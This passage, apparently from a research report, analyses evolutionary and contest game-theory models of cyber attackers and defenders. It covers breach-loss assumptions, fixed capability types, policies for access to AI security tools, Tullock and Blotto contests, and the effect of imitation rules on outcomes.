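The total loss from a breach, including the missed benefit, is 0.22 + 0.75 = 0.97 for a strong defender and 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65 for a weak one. Strong defence fails in 18% of attacks and weak defence in 25%, but the loss from each failure is about 50% larger for a strong defender. The average loss per attack is therefore 0.18 × 0.97 = 0.175 for a strong defender and 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.163 for a weak one. The difference is the 0.012 in the formula.

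Attacks would narrow the gap if a strong defender's breach loss were below about 0.153 instead of 0.22. Bashir and colleagues give reasons for strong defence's higher cost, effectiveness and benefit, but not for its larger breach loss, which they list only as a constraint. They justify the larger benefit by saying that better tools can deter attacks and reduce losses. The model already includes both effects, since deterrence lowers x and a more effective defence prevents more breaches, so the larger benefit may count them twice.

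### How sensitive the result is

The margins are so small that modest changes to the defenders' payoffs lead to quite different long-run outcomes. The attackers' payoffs in the table are unchanged.

| Change to the baseline | Strong minus weak, no attacks | Strong minus weak, under attack | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.010 | −0.022 | All attack, all weak |
| A breach costs every defender 0.22 | −0.010 | 0.008 | Attacks and strong defence rise and fall in cycles |
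| As above, and every defender has a benefit of 0.75 | −0.210 | −0.142 | All attack, all weak |
| Strong defence costs 0.395 | 0.005 | −0.007 | Either all attack and all weak, or no attacks and all strong |
| Strong defence costs 0.38 | 0.020 | 0.008 | No attacks, all strong |

Giving both grades of defence the same breach loss is enough to produce the cycle familiar from inspection games. Strong defence is worth buying when more than 56% of attackers are active, and attacks are profitable when fewer than 37% of defenders have strong defence. The population circles the point where both shares equal these thresholds, and small loops around it take about 218 time units.

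Giving both grades the same benefit as well makes strong defence much less competitive. An organisation then buys strong defence only to reduce the chance of a breach, so under constant attack it is worthwhile if

(p_H − p_L)(w + b_d) > c_dH − c_dL

With the baseline numbers, this condition becomes 0.07 × (w + b_d) > 0.21. Strong defence stops only seven more attacks in every hundred, so a breach would have to cost more than 3, about 14 times the extra cost of strong defence, for the condition to hold. In the table, a breach costs 0.97. The larger benefit in the published baseline makes it harder to see how little the extra effectiveness is worth, because it leaves strong defence only slightly behind.

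If strong defence costs less than 0.388, only about 5% below the baseline, it is a defender's better choice whatever the attackers do. Bashir and colleagues varied the parameters and reported that strong defence without attacks never becomes the dominant outcome, even when strong defence is cheap. This seems inconsistent with the payoffs, because below 0.388 copying should spread strong defence to all defenders.

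The random games also suggest that the baseline is only one case among many. In games that kept the six orderings, strong defence had an average share of 58% even without committed defenders, but the outcome varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Weak defence therefore does not necessarily win just because strong defence costs more.

### Which differences belong to the organisation

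If defenders choose their capability, some of the baseline values are hard to interpret. A hospital that downgrades its security still holds the same patient records, so the value of its data does not change. Yet in the model, its loss from a breach drops from 0.22 to 0.10 as soon as it switches, and the criminal's reward for breaking in drops from 1.90 to 1.60. A change in the cost of an attack would be easier to interpret, because that cost could well depend on the defence.

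It would make more sense to treat the breach loss as a fixed trait, so that some organisations would lose 0.22 in a breach and others 0.10, whichever defence they chose. Under constant attack, those with more to lose would choose strong defence, which would earn them 0.165 rather than 0.158. Those with less to lose would choose weak defence, but it would earn them only 0.0005 more. The strong defenders would then be the ones with the 0.22 loss, because organisations with more to lose had bought better protection.

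This outcome would look like the baseline judged by the average loss in each group, but it would respond differently to policy. In the published model, persuading a small firm to adopt strong defence more than doubles its loss in a breach, whereas in the version with fixed traits its loss stays the same.

### Models with fixed types

To model fixed capability, one can sort defenders into types and let each type have its own costs, losses and options. If type k makes up a share s_k of all defenders, and a share y_k of that type has strong defence, the replicator equation for the type is

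dy_k/dt = y_k(1 − y_k) × [payoff of strong defence for type k − payoff of weak defence for type k]

Attackers who choose targets at random respond only to the total, y = s_1y_1 + s_2y_2 + …, so the deterrence threshold stays at 37%. The equation assumes that firms copy only others of their own type.

A model can also have infinitely many types. Zusai (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, tracks the joint distribution of types and strategies, so a modeller could give every firm its own cost on a continuous scale. Zusai proves that equilibria are resting points of the dynamics and that they are stable in potential games, where a single function captures the incentives of all players. The stability result does not apply to an attack and defence game that cycles, because such a game is not a potential game.

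Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, give every agent its own protection cost and its own potential loss. Leaving risk aversion aside, an agent invests if

cost of protection < reduction in the probability of loss × size of the loss

Agents with the same potential loss therefore adopt protection in order of cost, starting with the lowest. The share that adopts is the share whose cost is below the cutoff. Since infections spread between agents, the cutoff also depends on how many others have protection. Lelarge and Bolot therefore look for a level of adoption consistent with the cutoff it produces.

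The same reasoning works for strong and weak defence. Suppose that firms pay different prices for strong defence and otherwise have the baseline payoffs. A firm then does better with strong defence if its price is below

0.400 − 0.012x

The cutoff falls only from 0.400 without attacks to 0.388 when every attacker is active. If more than 37% of firms can get strong defence for less than 0.388, they adopt it and attacks die out. The outcome therefore depends on the price facing the firm at the 37th percentile, and the average price can be misleading.

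Suppose strong defence costs 0.21 for 20% of firms, perhaps because they already have the staff to run it, and 0.42 for the other 80%. Only the 20% with the lower cost adopt it. If every firm paid the average cost of 0.378 instead, all of them would adopt it.

In other models, the most exposed firms adopt protection first. La (2015), in *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, groups organisations by their number of connections and lets each buy protection, buy insurance or do nothing. Only organisations with connections at or above a threshold invest in protection, and the threshold falls when infections spread more easily. La studies equilibria but does not model how organisations reach them. Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, model this process with replicator dynamics for agents who have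 different numbers of connections and can buy partly effective protection.

Some models include different types of defender but cannot predict which types will adopt protection. Hayel and Zhu (2015), in *Evolutionary Poisson Games for Controlling Large Population Behaviors*, study computer users who decide whether to buy antivirus software. Users interact in groups whose size follows a Poisson distribution, and the types differ in how quickly they recover from a virus. Protection costs 4. An unprotected user loses 5 if the virus spreads through the group, which happens when enough unprotected users recover slowly enough.

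The replicator equation leads to a unique stable mixture of protected and unprotected users. In one example, 10% of users recover quickly and the rest slowly. The protected share settles at 13% when groups average 10 users and at 56% when they average 20. But Hayel and Zhu study an equilibrium in which every type of user buys protection with the same probability, so differences between users affect the total amount of protection but not which types are more likely to have it.

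Hayel and Zhu also report that adding slow-recovering users to a resilient population can reduce protection, which they call "heterogeneity induced confidence". The payoffs in their model seem to rule this out. Replacing a user who recovers quickly with one who recovers slowly makes the virus more likely to spread at any given level of protection. This lowers the payoff from going unprotected, so the share of users with protection should rise. The dip in protection in their graphs may be a numerical error.

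Which firm decides the outcome also depends on how attacks work. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, give every user their own protection cost, insurance cost, potential loss and risk of attack. In a "weakest link" network, where everyone is only as safe as the least protected user, full protection is impossible if even one user finds insurance cheaper than protection. The user with the worst terms therefore decides the outcome, and the firm at the 37th percentile has no special role. Differences between users can also help when security depends on everyone's total effort, because Grossklags and colleagues find that if one user changes strategy, the others are less likely to follow in a more varied population.

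### When only 20% can afford strong defence

Suppose that 20% of defenders can afford strong defence and all of them use it. An attack on a random target then earns

0.8 × 0.300 − 0.2 × 0.508 = 0.138

The 20% of defenders with strong defence can do nothing more, and the other 80% keep their weak defence because they have no alternative. Attackers keep attacking, and the share of attacks that succeed falls only from 25.0% to 23.6%.

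Even if strong defence stopped every attack, attacking would still be profitable on average. An attack on a strong defender would lose only its cost of 0.85, so the average profit would be 0.8 × 0.300 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.07. Perfect defence would lower the deterrence threshold to 26%, but only 20% of defenders can afford strong defence.

If 40% could afford strong defence and used it, the average attack would lose 0.023 and attacks would die out. The defenders who couldn't afford it would benefit most, with their payoff rising from 0.188 to 0.35 without spending anything. Extending strong defence from 20% to 40% of organisations therefore does far more good than extending it from none to 20%. A pilot programme that stayed below the threshold would give little idea of what a larger one could achieve.

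A policymaker could instead make weak defenders more expensive to attack. With 20% of defenders strong, attacks stop being profitable when the cost of attacking a weak defender rises from 0.10 to about 0.27. Cheap measures that waste attackers' time might do this, even if they don't stop any more attacks.

All of these figures assume that the strong defenders want to keep their strong defence. At the baseline price of 0.41 they would not, because weak defence gives them a slightly higher payoff. Fixed capability limits how many organisations can adopt strong defence, but the capable ones still need a reason to buy it.

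### Whom firms compare themselves with

The equation for fixed types assumes that a small firm compares itself only with other small firms. A small firm may also compare itself with large ones, which can reverse the forecast.

In the earlier population, 20% of firms pay 0.21 for strong defence and 80% pay 0.42. When everybody attacks, the first group earns 0.365 with strong defence. The second group earns 0.188 with weak defence and would earn 0.155 with strong defence. If firms copy only within their own group, the second group keeps weak defence, so the share with strong defence stays at 20% and attacks continue.

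Now suppose firms compare themselves with any other firm, and switch with a probability proportional to how much more the other firm earns. A firm with weak defence sees the successful fifth earning 0.365 and copies their strong defence, although its payoff drops to 0.155. Some firms see weak defenders doing better and switch back, but with these numbers more switch to strong defence than from it. Once more than 37% of all firms have strong defence, attacks decline, and eventually every firm has it.

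In that final state, 80% of the firms earn 0.33 and could earn 0.35 by switching to weak defence. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although the population returns to it after small disturbances. When firms copy others whose costs are different, a stable state need not be a Nash equilibrium. The firms mistake the benefit of a low price for the benefit of strong defence. They all end up better off than under constant attack, because the mistake gets them past the deterrence threshold. Committed defenders whose strong defence is subsidised could influence others in the same way.

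A theorem by McAvoy and Hauert helps show when a modeller can replace unequal players with average ones. A game with location-dependent payoffs behaves approximately like one with average payoffs if the network is large, everyone has the same number of neighbours, and payoff differences affect copying only weakly. The theorem covers two kinds of imitation in which players consider their neighbours regardless of those neighbours' circumstances. A firm's fixed costs stay with it, as a location's would, so the theorem suggests that average costs are a reasonable guide if firms copy each other indiscriminately. If firms copy only those like themselves, using average costs can wrongly predict that all firms will adopt strong defence, as it does with these prices, at which only 20% will.

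A small accountancy firm probably knows more about other accountants' security than about a bank's, but it may also follow advice written for banks. Surveys asking firms whose example they followed when they last changed their security would help to settle which kind of copying is closer to reality.

### Three forms of differential access

Differential access to AI security tools is meant to help defenders more than attackers. The same tool can often serve both, since a system that finds software flaws can help a developer repair them or a criminal exploit them. If AI companies withhold such a system from everyone, defenders may be unprepared when attackers obtain something similar. Proposals describe three forms of access, with stricter forms for more dangerous tools. They also consider how securely a defender could handle a tool and how much others depend on that defender.

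Under **promote access**, developers make lower-risk tools widely available and encourage defenders to adopt them, for example with early access or financial help. Models in which defenders choose their capability fit this approach best, because any firm that sees another doing well with the tools can get them too. Bashir and colleagues use such a model, although they motivate it partly with tools that only trusted defenders can use. In the baseline, weak defence would lose its advantage if promotion made strong defence more than about 5% cheaper for everyone.

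But attackers can use open tools too. If these tools halved the cost of attacking both kinds of defender, attacking a strong defender would lose only 0.083 and attacking a weak one would earn 0.35. The deterrence threshold would rise from 37% to 81%. If the cost of attacking a strong defender fell below 0.342, attacking anyone would be profitable and there would be no threshold. A model of promoted access therefore needs to change both attackers' and defenders' payoffs.

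Under **manage access**, developers restrict riskier tools to selected groups, possibly in tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security companies might get a version with few restrictions, smaller trusted companies a more limited one, and everyone else the ordinary product. This calls for a model with fixed types based on eligibility, because an ineligible firm cannot copy an eligible one, however well the eligible one does. Bashir and colleagues' example of ChatGPT Enterprise being offered to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year also fits this model, since a private clinic cannot become a federal agency.

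In a model of managed access, the developer effectively chooses the share of defenders who can be strong. At the baseline values, attacks would remain profitable if the developer admitted 20% of defenders, but not if it admitted 40% and they adopted the tools. However, the defenders best able to handle a dangerous tool safely are often those who already have good security. Small firms may therefore end up in the lowest tier, and the number of strong defenders may grow by much less than the number admitted.

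Under **deny by default**, only a few carefully vetted defenders can use the most dangerous tools. Defenders' types are again fixed, but so few are strong that they hardly deter attacks. If 2% of defenders were strong, an attack on a random target would still earn 0.284, compared with 0.300 if none were.

The few defenders with access can still help others by using the tool to find flaws in widely used software and get them repaired, or by running realistic test attacks on hospitals and utilities that aren't allowed to use it themselves. In the model's terms, this would make weak defenders harder to attack without making any of them strong. With 2% of defenders strong, attacks would become unprofitable if the cost of attacking a weak defender rose from 0.10 to about 0.39. To represent this, a model has to let the work of a few defenders change p_L or c_aL for everyone else, but the strong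 and weak game keeps both fixed.

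## Making effectiveness depend on spending

In the models so far, a defence stops a fixed share of attacks at a fixed price. For one test in their May 2026 paper, Bashir and colleagues raised a defence's effectiveness p while keeping its cost at 0.20, and attacks died out once p passed about 0.55. An organisation can learn from this how effective its defence needs to be, but not what such a defence would cost or whether it would be worth buying. Bashir and colleagues also assume that criminals spend the same on an attack however good the defence is.

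Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of security investment provides part of what is needed, because its breach probability falls as the defender spends more, with each extra unit of spending helping less than the one before. According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), Gordon and Loeb showed for two families of breach-probability curves that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss without investment. This figure is unrelated to the 37% deterrence threshold. The model still lacks an attacker who reacts. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, objects that such models treat the threat as fixed, although real attackers adapt to what defenders do.

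### Contest success functions

A contest success function gives each side's probability of winning as a function of both sides' effort. The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980 in a study of people who spend money competing for political favours. For one attacker and one target, its simplest form is

breach probability = a / (a + θd)

where a is attack effort, d is defence effort, and θ is the number of units of attack effort that one unit of defence offsets. If a is 1, d is 3 and θ is 1, the defence stops 75% of attacks, like weak defence in the baseline. If the attacker then triples its effort, the same defence stops only 50%. Effectiveness is no longer a property of the defence alone.

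One justification for this formula is a race to find a software flaw. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a usable flaw, proportional to its search effort. If the defender's search works the same way, the probability that the attacker finds the flaw first is exactly a/(a + θd).

The formula is less plausible when defence effort is zero, because even the weakest attack is then certain to succeed. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Response Strategy for Coordinator Attack in Wireless Sensor Networks*, avoid this by adding each device's built-in resistance to whatever the defender spends.

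Hausken also raises both efforts to a power m, which measures how decisive a lead in effort is. At m = 0 effort makes no difference, m = 1 gives the simple formula, and as m grows the side with more effort becomes nearly certain to win.

### How much each side spends

Let b be the attacker's prize (b_a in the earlier models), w the defender's loss from a breach, and k and c the costs of one unit of attack and defence effort. Any benefit of not being breached can be added to w. The payoffs are

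attacker: b × a/(a + θd) − k·a

defender: −w × a/(a + θd) − c·d

Each side increases its effort until one more unit would bring in only what it costs. This gives two conditions:

b·θd/(a + θd)² = k

w·θa/(a + θd)² = c

Dividing the first by the second gives d/a = kw/(cb). Putting this ratio back into the contest formula gives the equilibrium breach probability:

P = cb / (cb + θkw)

The attacker spends bP(1 − P) and the defender spends wP(1 − P). In the table, b, w, k and c all equal 1, and only θ varies.

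| θ | Breach probability | Spending by each side | Attacker's profit | Defender's total cost, including breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Raising θ from 1 to 4 reduces both breaches and the security budget. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 also reduces breaches, but the budget rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Both sides spend most when they are evenly matched, because extra effort is then most likely to change the result. A bigger security budget could therefore mean that a defender is catching up or losing a lead.

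The breach probability depends on θ and c only through their ratio, so a vendor's figure for effectiveness is of little use without the price. If a new tool is twice as effective and costs twice as much per unit, the defender buys half as many units, spends the same amount and suffers the same number of breaches.

Equal proportional changes in the costs of attack and defence also cancel. If AI halves both k and c, both sides double their effort, and neither spending nor the breach probability changes. Differential access would reduce breaches only if it made defence cheaper or more effective relative to attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker whose AI investment also erodes the defender's effectiveness, which lowers θ. The attacker gains more from this investment when there is more defence to erode.

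This model also explains some differences in capability that the two-level model assumes. The small firm in the first example loses 6 in a breach and the hospital loses 20, while the criminal's prize is 4 in both cases. If θ, k and c are all 1, the firm spends 1.44 and has a 40% chance of being breached, while the hospital spends 2.78 and has a 17% chance. The hospital is better protected only because it has more to lose. A firm that can't raise the 1.44 would do worse than the formula predicts, because the formula puts no limit on what either side can spend.

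A similar cancellation occurs in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), where a firm's exposure grows as it uses AI more widely. A rational firm increases its defence in proportion, so wider use raises its security spending but not its breach probability.

### Deterrence when effort can vary

The attacker's equilibrium profit, bP², is always positive. Better defence weakens attacks but never stops them, because a small attack costs little and still has some chance of success. The two-level model has a deterrence threshold because an attack there has a fixed cost, such as 0.85 against a strong defender.

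A defender who commits to its spending first, as in a Stackelberg game, can do better. With θ = 4, a defence effort of 0.25 makes even the smallest attack unprofitable, so the defender pays 0.25 in total instead of 0.36. With θ = 1, deterring every attack would cost 1, as much as the breach itself, and the best choice for a defender who moves first is to spend the same 0.25 it would have spent anyway. With the other values at 1, full deterrence becomes the best choice once θ reaches 2.

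The attacker has to see the defender's commitment and believe it. Once attacks stop, the defender would benefit from spending less, and an attacker who expected this would come back. The defender commits first in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* and in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), in which the attacker gives up entirely if the defender has made the system secure enough. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, Lillethun and Sharma (2024) have both sides choose at the same time, because countries keep their cyber capabilities secret. A small firm's defences are probably also hard to see from outside, unless it can point to evidence such as a certificate or a long contract with a security company.

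### Several targets and a fixed budget

An organisation usually has many systems to protect and a fixed annual budget. The classic model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel described in 1921. Each side divides its budget among several battlefields, and whoever spends more on a battlefield wins it. When the budgets are close, both sides have to randomise their divisions, because an opponent who could predict a division could narrowly win most of the battlefields and abandon the rest.

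Unequal budgets make Blotto hard to solve. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) uses an easier variant, the General Lotto game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. Suppose the defender has an average of D to spend on each target and the attacker has a smaller average of A. The defender can spend a random amount on each target, drawn uniformly from 0 to 2D. An attack of size y, up to 2D, then succeeds with probability y/(2D), so the attacker's average success rate is at most A/(2D) however it divides its budget. The attacker can guarantee that rate by ignoring a share 1 − A/D of the targets and drawing its spending on each of the others from the same distribution as the defender.

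With the ratio formula, if both sides agree on the targets' values, they instead divide their budgets in proportion to those values. Every target then has the same breach probability, A/(A + θD), where A and D are now total efforts.

| Defender's budget compared with the attacker's | Breach probability, General Lotto | Breach probability, ratio formula with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
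| Twice as large | 25% | 33% |
| Four times as large | 12.5% | 20% |

A richer defender gains more when the larger effort always wins than under the ratio formula. The ratio formula seems to describe most cybercrime better, because a cheap phishing email sometimes gets past an expensive defence.

Hausken found that the breach probability for each component has the same form whether the two sides have fixed budgets or choose how much to spend. If the budgets are fixed, they replace the values that the two sides put on the system. The fixed-budget version suits organisations whose budgets reflect what they can afford rather than what they stand to lose.

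The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how the targets are connected. If the two sides have equal budgets and divide them equally between two systems, each system has a 50% chance of being breached. An attacker who needs to breach only one system succeeds 75% of the time, while one who needs to breach both succeeds 25% of the time. Hausken calls the attacker's advantage in the first case a substitution effect, because breaching either system is enough.

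Lillethun and Sharma reach a similar conclusion for a contest in which the larger effort always wins but neither side has a fixed budget. For example, a defender might stand to lose 4 from a breach and an attacker to gain 1, with each unit of effort costing either side 1. With one way in, the attacker stays away 75% of the time, the breach probability is 12.5%, and the defender spends 0.5 on average. With two ways in, the defender has to guard both while the attacker picks one at random, and both the breach probability and the defender's average spending double, to 25% and 1. Closing an unnecessary entry point can therefore help the defender more than a better tool would.

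Other models build unequal capability into Blotto games. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) allows one side's resources to be more effective than the other's and some resources to be in place before the game starts, like security features that come with a product. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026), the defender divides several kinds of resource among different types of attack. The paper bounds the outcome partly by considering attackers who put all their effort into one randomly chosen type of attack.

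People may also divide a budget badly. In *The Effect of Behavioral Probability Weighting in a Simultaneous Multi-Target Attacker-Defender Game*, Abdallah, Cason and colleagues (2021) give both sides fixed budgets and make success probabilistic. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both sides spend more on the more valuable assets under suitable conditions. In simulations, defenders who overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones spent too much of their budget on the most valuable assets, which could increase their true expected loss.

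In all these models, one defender owns every target. If the targets have different owners, one owner's spending can send attackers to another.

### Strong and weak defence as two points on a curve

In the baseline, weak defence stops 75% of attacks at a cost of 0.20, and strong defence stops 82% at a cost of 0.41. If attackers put the same effort into both kinds of target, a contest curve with m of about 0.58 fits both points. The odds of stopping an attack are 3 to 1 for weak defence and about 4.6 to 1 for strong defence, so roughly doubling the spending multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. This fit isn't evidence for the curve, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can nearly always fit two points. But the curve does describe how effectiveness changes with spending, which the two-level model leaves out.

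If a successful attack costs every defender 0.97 (the baseline figure for a strong defender, including the missed benefit) and attack effort stays the same, the best point on the curve is a defence that costs about 0.12 and stops 69% of attacks. An attacked organisation's total expected cost is 0.42 at that point, compared with 0.44 with weak defence and 0.58 with strong defence. Offering only weak and strong defence therefore leaves out the best choice, although weak defence comes close to it.

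The baseline attack costs, 0.85 against strong defence and 0.10 against weak, don't easily fit a single curve. If these costs measure effort, a strong defender spends about half as much as its attacker and a weak one twice as much, yet strong defence stops more attacks. With m = 1, a unit of spending on strong defence would have to be about six times as effective as a unit on weak defence. "Strong" would then mean better technology as well as a larger budget. The 0.85 might also include costs other than effort, such as a higher risk of arrest.

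A two-level model is a fair simplification when security comes in packages. For example, a firm either signs up for round-the-clock monitoring or doesn't. The simplification also works better for mass automated attacks, which involve much the same effort for every target, than for a criminal group that spends months on one bank. The model is a poor guide to policies that change budgets by a few per cent, because in the model such a policy either has no effect or makes a defender switch completely from one level to the other. A modeller could test the simplification by adding an intermediate level of defence and checking whether the forecast changes.

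### Static results and evolving behaviour

The spending formula, the Blotto and Lotto results, and the multi-target results of Hausken, Lillethun and Sharma, and Abdallah and colleagues all describe static equilibria.

*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) examines how two players in a single contest might reach equilibrium by taking turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's current effort. Equal players quickly approach the equilibrium. If one player's cost, relative to what it stands to win, is 4/25 of the other's or less, they may cycle instead. In the attack and defence contest, the equilibrium breach probability is then below about 14% or above about 86%.

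Their example with a cost ratio of one tenth corresponds to θ = 10 with everything else at 1. Attack effort rises from 0.003 to 0.24, and the defender responds with so much defence that no attack is worthwhile. The attacker stops, the defender cuts its effort to almost nothing, and the cycle starts again. Whether this cycle occurs depends on the starting point and on the tiny effort a player is assumed to make when the other makes none. In Ghosh and Goldberg's simulations, more equal players converged.

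The cycle occurs because players change their spending all at once. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) proves that players who move gradually towards their best reply converge to the equilibrium however unequal they are, as long as each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. Here, spending too much or too little lowers a defender's payoff even before the attacker reacts, unlike at the mixed equilibrium of the two-option game.

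Learning in Blotto games is harder to relate to real firms. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) simulated players who respond to their opponent's average past behaviour, and the strategy they learned mixed 11,008 allocations. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) gives a faster learning method that allows unequal budgets, and *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2021) evolves strategies for unequal players. Both use learning mainly to compute equilibria. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) comes closer to the models of copying, since it applies the replicator equation to a few strategies that people used in a Blotto game on Facebook. However, those players all had 100 troops and were not divided into separate groups of attackers and defenders.

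Players who copy successful rivals could also spend different amounts from players who calculate their best choice. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) show in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* that the evolutionarily stable effort differs from the Nash equilibrium and that contestants may together spend more than the prize is worth. When rivals copy whoever is ahead, a player can gain by hurting the others more than itself. This result probably doesn't carry over directly to cybersecurity, where defenders copy other defenders and hurting an attacker doesn't put one defender ahead of another.

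Liu and colleagues combine a contest function with an evolutionary game, but their model describes how the choice of which device coordinates a sensor network evolves, rather than how much anyone spends. There still seems to be no model in which defenders copy each other's security budgets while attackers copy each other's effort. The convergence results suggest that budgets might settle if firms changed them slowly, but those results apply to players who know their best reply, and a firm that copies its neighbour's budget may not know its own.

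## Modelling imitation and chance in a finite population

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. A regional group of clinics might have only a hundred members, so a few chance decisions could change what the rest copy. According to Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the population size. They are therefore on the order of 10% with 100 players and 1% with 10,000.

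To include chance, a modeller has to specify how each player decides, and different decision rules can give different forecasts.

### Three learning rules

Under the Fermi rule, a player looks at one other member of its group and copies that member's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the other player's payoff minus its own. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical physics. The selection intensity β works like an inverse temperature, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) explains. When β is zero the player tosses a coin, and when β is very large it always copies whoever earns more.

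In the baseline with strong and weak defence, a weak defender under attack earns 0.022 more than a strong one. A strong defender that compares itself with a weak one therefore copies it with probability 50.06% if β is 0.1, 50.6% if β is 1, and 90% if β is 100.

The Fermi rule allows for mistakes, since players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. It also works with negative payoffs, which are common in security. The Moran process, an older model from biology, requires positive fitness because players reproduce in proportion to it. The Fermi rule also needs little information, since each player compares only two payoffs. A player may also keep its own behaviour, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes.

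In a very large population, the Fermi rule makes the share of strong defenders, y, change at the rate y(1 − y) × tanh(βδ/2), where δ is the payoff advantage of strong defence. This rate has the same sign as the one in the replicator equation, so the stable uniform states are the same. When βδ is small, the two equations differ only in speed. When it is large, increasing the advantage hardly speeds up the change, because players already copy the better option almost every time.

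The endless cycles of attack and defence in the basic game depend partly on the imitation rule. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) studies a two-population game equivalent to matching pennies, in which one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The populations cycle forever under the replicator equation, but converge to the mixed equilibrium under a version adjusted by each population's average payoff, which is the large-population limit of the Moran process. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* traces the two equations to different rules for individual players and finds that population size can reverse the direction of change.

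Logit quantal response does not involve copying. Players estimate the payoff of every option and choose better ones more often, but not always. Hasan, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Cyber Defense Remediation against Advanced Persistent Threat in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this rule with a rationality parameter ς. The share p_i of players who choose option i changes at the rate

dp_i/dt = e^(ςU_i) / Σ_k e^(ςU_k) − p_i

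where U_i is the option's average payoff. At ς = 0 all options become equally common, and as ς grows the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Hasan and colleagues applied it to a test network for an electricity company, with three possible attacks and three defences. They set ς at 5 to represent medium rationality. The most harmful attack, which runs arbitrary code on a control server, earns the attacker 0.40 whatever the defender does, compared with 0.24 and 0.16 for the others. At equilibrium, 57% of attackers choose this attack and 73% of defenders install patches. Under the replicator equation, all attackers would eventually choose it and all defenders would install patches.

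For ς above 15, Hasan and colleagues report attack probabilities that add up to 1.24, so at least one must be wrong. With their payoffs, the formula gives the most harmful attack a probability of 0.89 at ς = 15.

### When the rules disagree

Logit players can adopt a behaviour that nobody else uses, whereas imitators can only copy one already in use. The two rules also produce very different results when payoffs are close. In the strong and weak baseline, logit players with ς = 5 settle at 48% strong defence and 39% attacking. Under the Fermi rule with β = 5, a population of 100 stays in universal attack and weak defence almost all the time.

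Imitation compounds small advantages. If players are slightly more likely to copy weak defence, its share grows, and the same bias applies again at the next decision. Under the logit rule, a gap of 0.02 makes players slightly more likely to choose weak defence, but the bias never builds up because they make each choice afresh.

The logit rule also ends the cycle in the version of the basic game where every unbreached organisation receives the benefit b_d. With ς = 5, logit players settle at 52% attacking and 79% defending, instead of circling the equilibrium of 22% attacking and 83% defending.

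The logit rule suits a bank or power company with analysts who can assess a product before anyone else in the sector uses it, while imitation suits small firms better. Either rule could fit attackers, since some criminals copy a successful scheme and others work out a new one.

### From one decision to a takeover

Suppose every attacker is attacking and all N defenders have weak defence, until one defender randomly switches to strong defence. Biologists call this a mutation. The new behaviour may die out or spread to every defender, and the probability that it spreads to every defender is its fixation probability.

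When i defenders use the new behaviour, the number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same at each step. For it to rise, the model has to pick a defender with the old behaviour, compare it with one who has the new behaviour, and have the first copy the second. The probabilities are

rise: (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−βδ))

fall: (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(βδ))

where δ is the new behaviour's payoff advantage. Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−βδ), however many defenders have already switched. The ratio stays constant because a defender's payoff depends only on the attackers, who all behave alike in the meantime.

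The process is now a gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with one chip keeps playing until the chips run out or reach N. If r = e^(−βδ), the fixation probability is

ρ = 1 / (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)) = (1 − e^(−βδ)) / (1 − e^(−Nβδ))

If neither behaviour has an advantage, the probability is 1/N, because each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose behaviour eventually takes over. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) equates this formula with the biological one for a mutant with a fixed relative fitness, here e^(βδ).

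The ratio of the fixation probability to that of the opposite change is e^((N−1)βδ), so even a tiny advantage can be decisive in a large enough population.

The table shows the formula's results for the strong and weak baseline, with N = 100 in each group and β = 0.1. A change that did not affect payoffs would have a 1% chance of taking over.

| Situation | Better-paid change | Payoff gain | Chance of takeover | Chance for the opposite change |
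|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defenders strong | Attackers stop | 0.508 | 4.98% | 0.03% |
| All defenders weak | Attackers start | 0.300 | 3.11% | 0.16% |
| All attackers attack | Defenders switch to weak | 0.022 | 1.11% | 0.89% |
| No attackers attack | Defenders switch to weak | 0.010 | 1.05% | 0.95% |

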